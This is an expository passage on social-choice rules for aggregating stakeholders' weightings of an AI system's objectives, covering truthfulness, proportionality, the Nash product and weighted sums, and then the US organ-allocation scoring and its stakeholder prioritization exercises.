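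The two rules give different results when stakeholders take extreme positions. If 100 people want the whole budget on one goal and 99 want it all on another, the welfare-maximising rule gives the first goal 100% and the second nothing, while Independent Markets gives them almost equal shares. Freeman and colleagues call a rule *proportional* if it divides the budget by headcount whenever each person wants all of it on a single goal. Independent Markets is proportional. When the two camps are close to equal, one person can shift the entire budget from one goal to the other under the welfare-maximising rule, whereas under Independent Markets any one person's effect shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

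A proportional rule can choose a split that every stakeholder likes less than another available split. If one stakeholder wants (80, 20, 0) and another wants (80, 0, 20), Independent Markets returns (60, 20, 20). The first goal gets 60 points although both stakeholders asked for 80, and both would have preferred (80, 10, 10). Freeman and colleagues noticed in preliminary simulations that the rule tends to move results towards an equal split. If a developer adds goals to the list, this tendency will probably take points from the goals people care about most.

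The welfare-maximising rule is the only one in the family that never leaves such an improvement unused, at least when the number of goals is no smaller than the square of the number of stakeholders. Brandt, Greger and colleagues (2024) proved in *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preferences* that with more than two goals and summed distance, no rule, inside or outside the family, is truthful, efficient and proportional at once.

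With two goals, the conflict disappears. Building on Moulin, Freeman and colleagues show that in this case any truthful rule that treats stakeholders alike, treats goals alike, and does not jump when a report changes slightly must be a moving-phantom mechanism, which here takes the median of the reports and fixed, symmetrically placed phantoms. Independent Markets is then the version with evenly spaced phantoms, the only proportional one. *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (de Berg, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) shows that with three or more goals, some truthful rules are not moving-phantom mechanisms.

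The two-goal result also assumes much less about stakeholders' preferences, which only have to be single-peaked. Brandt and colleagues prove that restricting those preferences further does not add any new continuous truthful rules. The guarantee requires summed distance only when there are three or more goals.

### Do people judge by summed distance?

Summed distance counts every point equally, whichever goal it belongs to and whether it is missing or surplus. It therefore implies that the developer, whose ideal is (60, 20, 20), is indifferent between (40, 30, 30) and (70, 30, 0) because both are 40 points away, even though the second gives privacy no weight.

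In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), Amster, Akirav and colleagues tested the assumption on members of an Israeli internet panel recruited to resemble the voting population. Participants first entered their ideal division of a public budget, for instance among defence, education and health. They then saw about ten pairs of other divisions and chose the better one in each. Two further pairs included the participant's own ideal budget, and the researchers excluded anyone who rejected it. These checks removed 31% of participants in polls with three budget items and 48% in polls with five. The paper reports 1,778 remaining responses in its abstract and 3,239 in its main text, but each poll was small, and most of the main ones kept between 60 and 90 people.

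Ten of the polls compared five models of how people judge a budget, two at a time, with four budget items. An algorithm picked pairs on which the two models disagreed most. Summed distance took part in four of these polls:

| Rival model | Always chose as summed distance predicts | Always chose as the rival predicts | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leontief (the worst-served item decides) | 22 | 4 | 68 |
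| Straight-line ($L_2$) distance | 2 | 22 | 64 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 1 | 13 | 68 |
| Cosine similarity | 11 | 51 | 134 |

The last two rivals are standard measures of how much two distributions or two vectors differ. Only 36 of the 334 participants in these polls always chose as summed distance predicts. The figures understate how well each model would predict ordinary choices, because participants had to match a model on all ten questions, and the questions were deliberately hard for one model or the other. But the same standard applied to the rivals, and three of the four clearly beat summed distance. None of the five models described most people. Across all ten polls, 58% of participants were not fully consistent with either of the two models their poll compared.

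Amster and colleagues ran other polls to find the reason. One took a set of deviations from the participant's ideal, such as 20 points too many on one item, 15 too few on another and 5 too few on the third, and rotated them among the items. If people judged budgets by summed distance, the rotation should not change their choices. Only 8 of 73 participants chose consistently across all the rotations. Another poll swapped surpluses and shortfalls, and 3 of 61 participants were fully consistent. The researchers also questioned 31 people who had given two items identical amounts, and 16 of them almost always preferred increasing the same one of the two. People evidently care about which item is off target, even when they want to spend the same on both.

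The general assumption that people prefer budgets closer to their ideal held up much better. Of 87 participants, 66 always preferred a budget that moved some items towards their ideal and none away from it, and another 13 did so nine times out of ten. This preference is a version of single-peakedness for several goals. The evidence thus supports the assumption that truthful rules need for two goals but counts against the one they need for three.

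An earlier American experiment had a similar result. Garg, Kamble and colleagues (2018), in *Iterative Local Voting for Collective Decision-making in Continuous Spaces*, had about 2,000 online workers adjust the US federal budget. In one version, workers could move each item by up to a set amount, regardless of how far they moved the others. Many made only small changes, even to items far from their stated ideal. They used 74% of the permitted movement on the two items they had ranked most important and 61% on the two least important. Garg and colleagues conclude that people are nearly indifferent over wide ranges, perhaps wider for items they care less about.

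The workers' stated ideals were unreliable, since the most common answer for every item was the slider's starting position. A worker who leaves the slider there is not lying, so no aggregation rule can correct for this.

### Lies that pay when losses have another shape

A different shape of loss can turn a harmless lie into a profitable one. The running example has three such cases under Independent Markets, all starting from the honest result of (40, 30, 30):

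| Misreport | New result | Summed distance | When it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer reports (60, 0, 40) | (40, 20, 40) | 40 → 40 | Surplus safety bothers the developer more than surplus privacy |
| Users report (50, 10, 40) | (46.7, 23.3, 30) | 20 → 20 | Users judge by straight-line distance, which falls from 14.1 to 12.5 |
| Users report (35, 20, 45) | (35, 32.5, 32.5) | 20 → 25 | Users judge by the worst-served goal, which rises from 75% to 81% of what they wanted |

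The first case is probably the most realistic, because companies and regulators can usually compromise on some goals but not others, and the Israeli and American data suggest that the same is true of ordinary people. If each point of surplus safety counts double for the developer, its loss falls from 50 to 40. Indifference has the same effect, because a developer that hardly minds whether privacy gets 20 points or 40 can inflate its reported weight for privacy to hold safety down without hurting itself.

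The third case uses Leontief utilities, which define a stakeholder's satisfaction as the smallest ratio, across goals, of what a goal receives to what the stakeholder wanted for it. Brandt and colleagues favour this model where every item needs adequate representation, because satisfaction falls to zero if any goal the stakeholder wanted receives nothing. They also give an example in which a stakeholder gains by lying under Independent Markets. However, the Israeli participants rarely chose as the Leontief model predicts, and it lost to summed distance by 22 to 4.

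Brandt and colleagues cite a theorem by Zhou that resembles the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It shows that if stakeholders may hold any continuous and convex preferences (roughly, ones under which a mixture of two divisions is never worse than the poorer of the two), the only truthful rules are dictatorships and rules whose possible results all lie on a line or curve. To design any other truthful rule for three goals, designers have to assume something more specific about how people value results that differ from their preferred division.

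Amster and colleagues therefore recommend polling the people concerned before relying on the assumption, and have published their software for doing so. Polling could work for a large public. It is less convincing with three organisations, because an organisation that would lie about its ideal point could also lie about how much it minds each kind of deviation from it.

The gains in the table are small, though, and each depends on knowing roughly what the other two stakeholders will report. Under the plain average, the regulator can tell that it should exaggerate safety without knowing the other reports. Independent Markets at least removes this obvious way to gain by lying, even if stakeholders do not judge by summed distance.

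### Counting one report several times

So far each stakeholder has had the same influence weight. A developer might want to give the regulator more influence, or give a body that represents millions of users more influence than a single company. *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (2026) defines weighted moving-phantom mechanisms that allow this. They give the same result as the ordinary rule applied to a list that repeats each report as many times as its influence weight. The number of phantoms grows with the list.

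If the regulator's report counts more than once in the running example, the results are:

| Regulator's influence weight | Independent Markets | Welfare-maximising rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (40, 30, 30) | (40, 30, 30) |
| 2 | (35, 35, 30) | (35, 35, 30) |
| 3 | (28, 42, 30) | (10, 60, 30) |

At a weight of 3, the regulator holds a majority of the five votes, so its report is the median on every goal. Because those medians add up to 100, the welfare-maximising rule adopts the regulator's ideal point. When influence weights are set under that rule, it therefore matters whether any stakeholder holds more than half the total. Independent Markets has no such threshold, and increasing the regulator's weight shifts the result gradually.

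Extra weight gives a stakeholder no reason to lie. If the regulator changes its three copies from the truth to a lie one at a time, each change is a misreport by a single voter whose ideal point is (10, 60, 30). By the proof above, no such change can bring the result closer to that point, so the three together cannot either. The same reasoning applies to three separate organisations that share an ideal point and agree to lie together.

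Influence weights need not be whole numbers. Under Independent Markets, weights of 1.5, 1 and 1 are equivalent to including 3, 2 and 2 copies of the stakeholders' reports, because duplicating every report leaves the result unchanged. For rules that choose a single number, Jennings and colleagues extend medians with phantoms from whole-number weights to fractions in the same way, and then to any real numbers by continuity.

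The rules cannot protect the choice of influence weights from manipulation. Under both rules in the table, adding an honest report never leaves its sender worse off, so a second or third copy may help and cannot hurt. A stakeholder that cannot gain by misreporting its goal weights can still gain by arguing for a larger influence weight or by registering two subsidiaries as separate stakeholders.

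## Fair shares of influence and the Nash product

If *n* stakeholders have equal influence weights, each can claim control over 1/*n* of the objective, or 20 points each if five stakeholders divide 100 points. Fair division, the study of how to split something among people with competing claims, takes this approach. Averaging applies the claim literally, since, as de Berg and colleagues point out, it amounts to giving every stakeholder an equal share of the budget to allocate as they like. But averaging also rewards exaggeration, and stakeholders who allocate their shares separately may miss a joint plan that all of them prefer. Much of fair division therefore looks for guarantees about the result and leaves the method open.

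### Proportionality and the core

When every stakeholder wants all the points on one goal, Independent Markets divides the points among the goals in proportion to how many stakeholders support each. This guarantee, called proportionality, is weak because it doesn't apply if even one stakeholder wants points on more than one goal.

The core is a stronger guarantee that also covers stakeholders with mixed interests. Each group's share of the points is proportional to its size, so four stakeholders out of ten have 40 of the 100 points. A group has a valid objection if it could divide its share in a way that every member prefers to the actual result. A result is in the core if no group of any size has a valid objection. This includes the group of all stakeholders, so no other division of the 100 points can be better for everyone. *Fair mixing* (2017) describes a weaker requirement for decisions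 that a group makes repeatedly. If 10% of the group's members have the same tastes, they should like the outcome at least 10% of the time.

### Maximising a product

The Nash product rule chooses the division $q$ that maximises the product of the stakeholders' utilities:

$$\max_q \; u_1(q) \times u_2(q) \times \dots \times u_n(q).$$

John Nash proposed the Nash product in 1950 as a solution to bargaining problems, in which the parties share a gain if they agree and get a fallback if they don't. His version counts only the utility each party gets above its fallback.

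Suppose an objective divides its weight between two goals, with a share $x$ for the first and $y = 1 - x$ for the second. The users care only about $x$, so their utility is $x$. The regulator cares only about $y$. The developer values $x$ fully and $y$ half as much, so its utility is $x + y/2$, or $(1+x)/2$. If all the fallbacks are zero, the product is

$$x\,(1-x)\,\frac{1+x}{2} = \frac{x - x^3}{2},$$

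which is highest at $x = 1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.577$. The users then have a utility of 0.577, the regulator 0.423 and the developer 0.789. Maximising the sum of the utilities instead would put all the weight on $x$ and leave the regulator with nothing.

The regulator does better under the product because gains and losses are weighed as percentages, and a loss of a given size is a larger percentage for someone who has less. At $x = 0.577$, moving another 0.01 of weight from $y$ to $x$ would raise the users' utility by 1.7% and the developer's by 0.6%, but it would lower the regulator's by 2.4%, which cancels both gains.

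We can use this to show that a minority gets its fair share. At the maximum, no switch to another division can bring percentage gains that add up to more than the percentage losses. In other words, if we divide each stakeholder's utility after the switch by its utility before, the $n$ ratios add up to at most $n$. Suppose $k$ stakeholders care only about safety, which has a share $p$ of the weight. Putting all the weight on safety would multiply the utility of each of the $k$ by $1/p$. Those ratios alone add up to $k/p$, so $k/p \le n$, and safety must already have at least $k/n$ of the weight.

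In *Funding Public Projects*, Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2020) argue for the Nash product using the example of an Italian programme that lets each taxpayer direct 0.5% of their income tax to one organisation. Over 10 million people took part in 2017. If taxpayers could list several organisations and the government maximised total satisfaction, all the money would usually go to the most popular one. The Nash product instead gives a result in the core, and each person's contribution can always be traced to organisations they listed.

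### Hiding a popular interest

The developer in the example can do better by claiming to care only about $x$. The rule then maximises the product $x \times (1-x) \times x$, which is highest at $x = 0.667$. The developer's true utility rises from 0.789 to 0.833, while the regulator's falls from 0.423 to 0.333. The regulator's utility cannot fall further because it cares about only one goal, and the rule guarantees that goal at least a third of the weight whatever the others report.

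The Nash product rule can reward misreporting because it favours whoever seems to be doing badly. Brandl and colleagues note that people can gain by pretending to like popular projects less than they do. Others will fund those projects anyway, and the rule then compensates the liar through other projects.

The gain from misreporting can be much larger. *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (Aziz, Lederer and Vollen, 2026) gives a construction in which stakeholders only say which goals they approve of, and their utility is the total weight on those goals. In a version with six stakeholders and five goals, two stakeholders approve only of safety. Three approve of helpfulness and all but one of privacy, accuracy and speed, each leaving out a different goal. The sixth approves of everything except helpfulness. Honest reports give safety and helpfulness 50 points each,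 so every stakeholder has 50 points on goals they approve of. If the sixth hides its approval of safety, safety drops to 33.3 points and the other four goals get 16.7 each. The sixth then has 83.3 points on goals it approves of, while the two that approve only of safety fall from 50 to 33.3.

Aziz and colleagues prove that under the Nash product, a stakeholder cannot more than double their own utility by lying, and a group that lies together cannot more than double the utility of every member. They also prove that no rule can limit these gains to a smaller factor if it guarantees what they call average fair share, meaning that when a group's members all approve the same goal, their average utility is at least the group's share of the stakeholders.

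In their simulations with 100 voters and 10 goals, at least one voter could gain by lying in nearly every case, but the largest possible gain averaged 11% to 18%, depending on how the researchers generated the preferences. Under another fair rule, they found a case where one voter could multiply their own utility by 37 by lying.

They suggest that gains this small may not be worth the effort of learning what the others want and working out the best lie. That is plausible for one voter among a hundred. But the effort is small when there are three organisations that already know each other's positions, and the developer in the example only has to keep quiet about an interest.

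### Overstating a fallback

In Nash's bargaining version, stakeholders can also lie about what they would get without an agreement. If the developer claims a fallback of 0.5, the rule counts its utility as $(1+x)/2 - 1/2$, or $x/2$. The result is again $x = 0.667$, so this lie helps the developer exactly as much as hiding its interest in $y$. If the developer instead claims it could get 0.8 by releasing the system on its own terms, $x$ rises to 0.824 and the developer's utility to 0.912.

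The limit of two does not apply here, because it assumes that reported utilities are never negative, and subtracting a fallback makes some of them negative. Suppose one users' body faces two regulators that care only about $y$. With honest fallbacks of zero, $x$ is a third. If the users' body claims a fallback of 0.7, $x$ rises to 0.8, which is 2.4 times as much.

A party that overstates its fallback risks making the claims impossible to satisfy together. If the developer insists on 0.9, which requires $x$ to be at least 0.8, and the regulator insists on 0.3, no division satisfies both, and everyone gets their true fallback. An organiser can also reduce the problem by checking the claims, since whether a company could release a system without the regulator's consent is partly a matter of law. Setting every fallback to zero prevents parties from gaining influence by overstating them, but ignores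 real differences in what the parties could do alone.

### Efficiency, truthfulness and a minimal fair share

No rule can keep the Nash product's efficiency and fairness and also ensure that stakeholders can't gain by misreporting their priorities. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences* for stakeholders who either approve or disapprove of each goal. For fairness, the proof requires only positive share, a very weak condition under which everyone gets some weight, however little, on a goal they approve of.

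A short version of the proof assumes that the rule treats stakeholders alike and goals alike. It needs five stakeholders and four goals, A to D:

| Stakeholder | Honest approvals | Approvals when the fifth lies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A |
| 2 | A, C | A, C |
| 3 | A, D | A, D |
| 4 | B, C | B, C |
| 5 | A, B | B, D |

1. With honest reports, swapping B and C gives the same set of ballots, so these two goals must get equal weight. Stakeholder 4 approves only of B and C, so by positive share that weight is above zero. Some weight therefore goes to C, which stakeholder 5 doesn't approve of.
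2. When stakeholder 5 lies, C and D are interchangeable and must get equal weight. If that weight were above zero, the rule could move C's weight to A and D's weight to B. Judged by the ballots, stakeholder 1 would gain and nobody would lose, so an efficient rule must give C and D nothing.
3. All the weight is then on A and B, the two goals that stakeholder 5 truly approves of, so the lie has paid.

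Under the Nash product, the lie raises stakeholder 5's utility from 87 points to 100. With at least six stakeholders and four goals, the theorem holds even for rules that treat stakeholders or goals unequally. Brandl and colleagues used a computer to find the proof of this version, which goes through 386 sets of ballots. An earlier theorem from 2005 needed 17 goals and a stronger fairness condition.

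Each of three well-known rules gives up one of the three properties. The conditional utilitarian rule lets each stakeholder direct an equal share of the points to whichever of its approved goals has the most support overall. The last column applies the rules to the right-hand ballots above, taking them as honest:

| Rule | Efficient | Fair share | Truthful | Weights on A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
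| Sum of utilities | Yes | No | Yes | 100, 0, 0, 0 |
| Conditional utilitarian | No | Yes | Yes | 60, 20, 10, 10 |
| Nash product | Yes | Yes | No | 60, 40, 0, 0 |

The conditional utilitarian result is wasteful because (70, 30, 0, 0) would give stakeholder 1 another 10 points without making anyone else worse off. The rule is still probably the best of the three for an organiser who worries more about lying than about waste. The sum is truthful only because approvals don't let stakeholders exaggerate how much they like a goal. If they report degrees of liking instead, every efficient rule except a dictatorship can be manipulated, as Hylland proved in 1980.

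### Truthful rules for point splits

For point splits judged by summed distance, Brandt and colleagues ruled out a similar combination of efficiency, truthfulness and fairness. De Berg and colleagues asked whether truthful rules outside the phantom family could be fairer. They built some by capping the output of a phantom rule. If a goal gets more than a threshold, such as half the points, the capped rule divides the excess equally among the other goals. Such a rule can produce a split that differs from what everyone wants. With a threshold of 50, for example, a group whose members all want (90, 10, 0) gets (50, 30, 20). De Berg and colleagues also found a truthful rule outside the family that respects unanimity, but they proved this only for two stakeholders and three goals.

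These new rules do not improve the worst case. Suppose one stakeholder wants the points split equally among three goals and another wants all 100 on helpfulness. De Berg and colleagues prove that every truthful rule returns the equal split in this case if it treats stakeholders alike and goals alike, and does not jump when a report changes slightly. The average would be (66.7, 16.7, 16.7). The second stakeholder could have put 50 points on helpfulness with its own half of the budget, but helpfulness gets only 33.3, so the result is not in the core. With three goals, a phantom rule called Ladder already guarantees that the result is never further from the average than in this example.

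Fairness is even harder to achieve when budgets come in whole units, such as hiring slots. *Discrete Budget Aggregation* considers a modest requirement called justified representation. With $n$ stakeholders and $b$ units, if at least $n/b$ stakeholders want something spent on the same goal, at least one unit must go to a goal that one of them wants. No truthful rule that treats stakeholders alike can always satisfy this requirement.

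A related proof in the same paper shows the source of the problem. Three stakeholders have three units to divide. Each wants one unit to go to a shared goal and the other two to a separate goal of its own. If the shared goal gets its unit, only two remain for the three separate goals, so at least one stakeholder's own goal gets nothing. That stakeholder can pretend not to care about the shared goal and ask for all three units for its own goal. A rule with a somewhat stronger representation guarantee must then fund that goal, and it must still fund the shared goal for the other two stakeholders. The developer used the same trick when it hid its interest in $y$.

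If stakeholders may report fractions but the result must be in whole units, the only truthful rules that can produce every possible division are dictatorships. This matters less when the budget is large, because an organiser can round each report to whole units and then apply a truthful whole-unit rule. With three goals, a stakeholder who lies can then reduce their summed distance by at most three units, however large the budget is.

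### When the product is truthful

The conflict disappears if stakeholders have Leontief utilities, which measure satisfaction by the worst-served goal. Brandt and colleagues prove that the Nash product is then efficient and in the core, and that no group can help one member by lying together without hurting another. The Nash product is the only continuous rule that combines this protection with the core.

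In the running example, the Nash product under Leontief utilities gives each goal 33.3 points. The developer gets 56% of the 60 points it wanted for helpfulness, the regulator gets 56% of the 60 it wanted for safety, and the users get 83% of the 40 they wanted for each of helpfulness and privacy. Each stakeholder's third of the points goes entirely to a goal on which it gets the smallest fraction of what it wanted. If the regulator reports (0, 100, 0), its third still goes to safety and the result does not change. Averaging produced the same division when all three stakeholders exaggerated, but the Nash product produces it when they report honestly.

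The result depends heavily on the utility model, which fitted the Israeli participants poorly. The model may suit an organisation with minimum requirements on several goals better than it suits the public, but an organiser would need evidence of that before relying on it. With only two goals, the model does not matter because the rule gives the same result as the median with evenly spaced phantom votes.

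### Weighted sums and shifting weights

Work on AI alignment often starts from a weighted sum instead of a product. The justification is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, which *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) calls the seminal work on combining preferences under risk. Suppose that all the stakeholders and the system itself maximise expected utility, and that the system prefers one option to another whenever all the stakeholders do. Then the system's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

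$$U = w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + \dots + w_nu_n,$$

give or take a constant. The theorem doesn't say what the influence weights $w_i$ should be. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that even people who accept this sum as an ideal may often do better with other rules in practice.

Utilities have no natural unit, so a stakeholder can multiply all its reported utilities by ten and get ten times the influence on a sum. This doesn't change how the Nash product ranks divisions, because the product is multiplied by ten for every division. Adding a constant to one's reported utilities leaves the ranking of divisions by their sum unchanged but can change their ranking by the Nash product, as overstating a fallback can. A designer therefore has to check stakeholders' units when using the sum and their zero points when using the product.

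Putting everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 fixes the units, but a small lie can still flip the whole result when utilities are summed. In the earlier example with goals $x$ and $y$, suppose the regulator has an influence weight of 1.6 and the others have a weight of 1. Goal $y$ then scores 2.1 (1.6 from the regulator and 0.5 from the developer) and goal $x$ scores 2, so maximizing the sum puts everything on $y$. If the developer hides its interest in $y$, that score falls to 1.6 and everything goes to $x$. The developer's utility doubles from 0.5 to 1, and the regulator's falls to 0.

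Harsanyi's theorem also requires everyone to agree on the probabilities. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) mentions this as a caveat, and the AI researcher Andrew Critch made it the starting point of *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017). When stakeholders have different beliefs, a fixed weighted sum can miss deals that they would all accept. The remedy is to multiply each stakeholder's influence weight by the probability they had given to what the system then observes, so those who predict well gain influence. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), a later version of this work, compares this to settling bets.

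Suppose the developer and the regulator start with equal influence. The developer puts the chance of a serious incident in the first month at 10%, and the regulator puts it at 40%. If an incident happens, their weights become 0.1 to 0.4, which gives the regulator 80% of the influence. If none happens, the weights become 0.9 to 0.6, which gives the developer 60%. By its own forecast, each expects to hold 56% of the influence on average, so both prefer this arrangement to a fixed equal split.

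Stakeholders can then misreport their forecasts too. If the regulator wants only to maximise its expected influence and knows the developer's forecast, its best report is about 33% instead of its true forecast of 40%. This raises its expected share only from 56% to 56.3%. A stakeholder can probably gain much more by controlling what the system observes. For example, if the developer keeps the incident log, it can make its own forecast look right by leaving incidents out.

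## Organ allocation scores in the United States

In the United States, a computer uses a score to rank the patients who could receive a donor lung. The score is a weighted sum of patient attributes, such as medical urgency. Here the attributes are the goals, and their weights are the goal weights. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), the national body that writes the allocation rules, calls this scoring approach continuous distribution. Its board approved the approach for all organs in December 2018, and the lung score came into use on 9 March 2023. Before setting the lung weights, OPTN asked surgeons, patients, donor families and others what should matter most. It has also asked for people's priorities on kidneys, livers and hearts.

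### A weighted sum of attributes

The older rules sort patients into classes, for instance by urgency, blood type and distance from the donor hospital. A patient just outside a boundary can end up far behind one just inside it. Continuous distribution replaces the classes with a composite allocation score. In the terms of OPTN's *Update on Continuous Distribution of Livers and Intestines, 2023* (2023), a rating scale sets how much credit a patient gets on one attribute, and a weight reflects how much that attribute matters. With ratings $r_j$ between 0 and 1 and weights $w_j$ that add up to 100,

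$$\text{score} = w_1r_1 + w_2r_2 + \dots + w_Lr_L.$$

Suppose the weights are 60 for urgency, 30 for being a child and 10 for being close to the donor hospital. An adult with an urgency rating of 0.9 and a proximity rating of 1, for being in the same city as the donor, scores 54 + 0 + 10 = 64. A child with an urgency rating of 0.5 and a proximity rating of 0.2 scores 30 + 30 + 2 = 62, so the adult gets the first offer.

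The effect of a weight depends on its rating scale. Before consulting anyone about lungs, the OPTN hired a research firm to estimate which weights would best reproduce the old lung allocation rules, and the estimate for proximity was 81%. Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*, explains that this figure compares a patient at the donor hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, which may be too far for a lung to travel. At more realistic distances, proximity still counted most, but for far less than 81%. A stakeholder who cannot get a bigger weight for proximity can therefore ask for a steeper rating scale.

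### The analytic hierarchy process

The OPTN collected priorities with the analytic hierarchy process, a method that Thomas Saaty introduced in 1977. Participants see two attributes at a time and decide which should count for more, all else being equal. In the lung and kidney exercises they also said by how much, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely important). The lung exercise compared six attributes in 15 pairs, and the average participant spent eight minutes on it.

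Suppose a participant considers urgency twice as important as priority for children and six times as important as proximity, and priority for children three times as important as proximity. The answers fill a grid in which each entry shows how much more the row counts than the column:

| | Urgency | Children | Proximity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Children | 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
| Proximity | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 |

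Saaty's method takes the weights from the grid's principal eigenvector. With three attributes, this gives the same result as multiplying the entries $a_{ij}$ in each row, taking the cube root and rescaling to 100:

$$w_i = 100 \times \frac{(a_{i1}a_{i2}a_{i3})^{1/3}}{\sum_k (a_{k1}a_{k2}a_{k3})^{1/3}}.$$

The cube roots are 2.29, 1.14 and 0.38, and the weights are 60, 30 and 10.

If the participant inflates one judgment, calling priority for children nine times as important as proximity, the cube roots become 2.29, 1.65 and 0.26, and the weights become 54.4, 39.3 and 6.3. The weight on urgency falls by more than five points even though the participant changed no answer about urgency. With these weights the child would score 68 and the adult 55, so the child would get the first offer.

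Suppose the organiser averages this participant's weights with those of nine others, whose average is (60, 20, 20). If the participant reports honestly, the result is (60, 21, 19), at a summed distance of 18 from their ideal. With the inflated judgment, the result is (59.4, 21.9, 18.6) and the distance falls to 17.3. The participant therefore gains by exaggerating, as they can when point splits are averaged.

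The inflated answer contradicts the other two. If urgency counts twice as much as children and children count nine times as much as proximity, urgency should count 18 times as much as proximity, not six. Analysts can measure such contradictions, but a participant who adjusts every answer to the same false priorities will not produce any. The scale's maximum rating of 9 limits exaggeration more effectively. With six attributes, a participant can give one of them at most $9/(9+5)$, or 64%, of the total weight, compared with 100% in a point split. Reaching 64% requires rating that attribute 9 against each of the others and treating the others as equal.

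### What the four exercises found

The lung exercise in 2020 drew 196 participants, of whom 44% worked in transplant hospitals and 31% were patients. When each group was weighted equally, access for patients under 18 ranked first and efficient placement last. Only hospital professionals put medical urgency first. Organ procurement organisations are the regional bodies that recover organs from deceased donors and offer them to hospitals. Their staff gave the top rank to priority for people who had once donated an organ, which every other group ranked last or next to last. Procurement staff also rated efficient placement higher than any other group did.

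In 2022, 431 people took part in a prioritization exercise for kidney allocation. Hospital professionals made up 65%, other professionals in medicine, transplantation or research 11%, patients 10%, procurement staff 8%, laboratory professionals 6% and the general public 1%. In *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, Larkin (2022) gives the results raw and with the six groups weighted equally, because the raw figures are skewed towards hospital professionals. She also reminds the kidney committee that the exercise is not an opinion poll. Overall, participants gave the most weight to urgent patients who cannot get dialysis and the least to patients who live near the donor hospital.

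Equal weighting corrects for the turnout of hospital staff, but it lets people gain influence by registering in a smaller group, which a strategyproof rule would not prevent. The general public made up 1% of participants, about four people, and had a sixth of the influence. If four more people with a shared agenda had signed up as members of the public, together they would have had about a twelfth of the total. Participants stated their own connection to transplantation, and some could honestly choose between several. A hospital professional who had also received a transplant would have had more than six times as much influence by registering as a patient.

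The liver exercise in 2023 was the largest, with 1,033 participants. OPTN's *Update on Continuous Distribution of Livers and Intestines* (2023) reports that patients and caregivers were the biggest group and ranked the priorities differently from hospital professionals. At a committee meeting that OPTN (2023) summarised, one member asked whether so few people could speak for everyone involved in transplantation, and whether children and intestine patients were properly represented. The vice chair replied that the committee's job was to incorporate the results into its own preferences.

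Hearts followed in 2024, with 702 responses. Messick (2024), in *Continuous Distribution of Hearts Update, Summer 2024*, gives the weights by group, in percent:

| Factor | Patients and caregivers (138) | General public (66) | Hospital professionals (396) | Procurement staff (90) | Laboratory professionals (12) | Groups weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High medical urgency | 37.5 | 36.5 | 37.2 | 37.9 | 37.8 | **37.4** |
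| Child | 22.4 | 24.5 | 24.9 | 24.5 | 22.2 | **23.7** |
| Prior living donor | 13.8 | 14.9 | 13.8 | 14.2 | 13.7 | **14.1** |
| Hard to match biologically | 10.9 | 10.1 | 10.4 | 10.8 | 11.8 | **10.8** |
| Good post-transplant outcomes | 6.7 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 6.4 | **6.2** |
| Long wait | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 4.4 | **4.6** |
| Very close to the donor | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 3.6 | **3.2** |

Unlike the liver groups, all five heart groups ranked the factors in the same order. The widest gap between any two groups on any factor is 2.7 points.

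### Reasons to skew the answers

A team of computer scientists and heart surgery researchers doubts that such answers can be taken at face value. Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, argue that the people who answer have a stake in the result:

- Transplant centres want to perform many operations. A small rural centre gains if organs travel further and an urban centre loses, so the two have opposite reasons to misstate how much distance should matter.
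- Patients and their families can inflate whichever attribute would improve their own chances.
- Centres can also influence which attributes enter the score. When a committee chooses between survival one year and five years after transplant, each centre will favour the horizon that makes its own record look better.

For their second point, they cite a survey, which was apparently this same heart exercise, that gave prior living donors a weight of 13.9%. A past kidney donation doesn't indicate how urgently someone needs a heart, so if the pool of patients and organs were fixed, the weight should arguably be zero. They concede that a positive weight could encourage more people to donate.

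These are arguments from incentives, and Anagnostides and colleagues offer no evidence that anyone skewed an answer in the exercises. They do have evidence that hospitals respond to allocation rules. In 2018 new heart allocation rules gave higher priority to patients on a balloon pump, a temporary device that supports the heart. The share of transplant patients who had been on one beforehand then rose from 7.0% to 24.9%. Anagnostides and colleagues acknowledge that some doctors would call this a sensible correction to a crude measure of urgency. Fitting a pump moves a particular patient up the list at once. But if the organisers average the weights within each group, a hospital professional who overstated a factor by 50 points in the heart exercise would have moved the overall figure by only 0.03 points, and one of the 12 laboratory professionals would have moved it by 0.8 points.

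The rural and urban example also raises the question of what counts as a misreport. The exercise asks which patient ought to have priority, so a centre that answers according to its own interests misstates its view of what is fair, even if it reports those interests accurately. Anagnostides and colleagues recommend mechanism design as a guide for collecting and combining priorities. A strategyproof rule would remove the centre's reason to exaggerate, but the weights would still reflect its self-interest.

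### What agreement among the groups can show

The heart results count against the simplest suspicion, that each profession pushes its own interest. Procurement staff would save effort if hearts were transplanted nearby, yet they gave proximity less weight than any other group did. Hospital professionals gave good outcomes slightly less weight than patients did, even though the government monitors hospitals on survival one year after transplant.

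Self-interest also does not easily explain the weight for prior living donors. Patients gave it 13.8%, the same as hospital professionals and less than the general public. Few heart patients have donated an organ, so most would lose a little from this priority. The group figures do not support the heart committee's explanation that the weight was higher than it had expected because many patients and caregivers responded.

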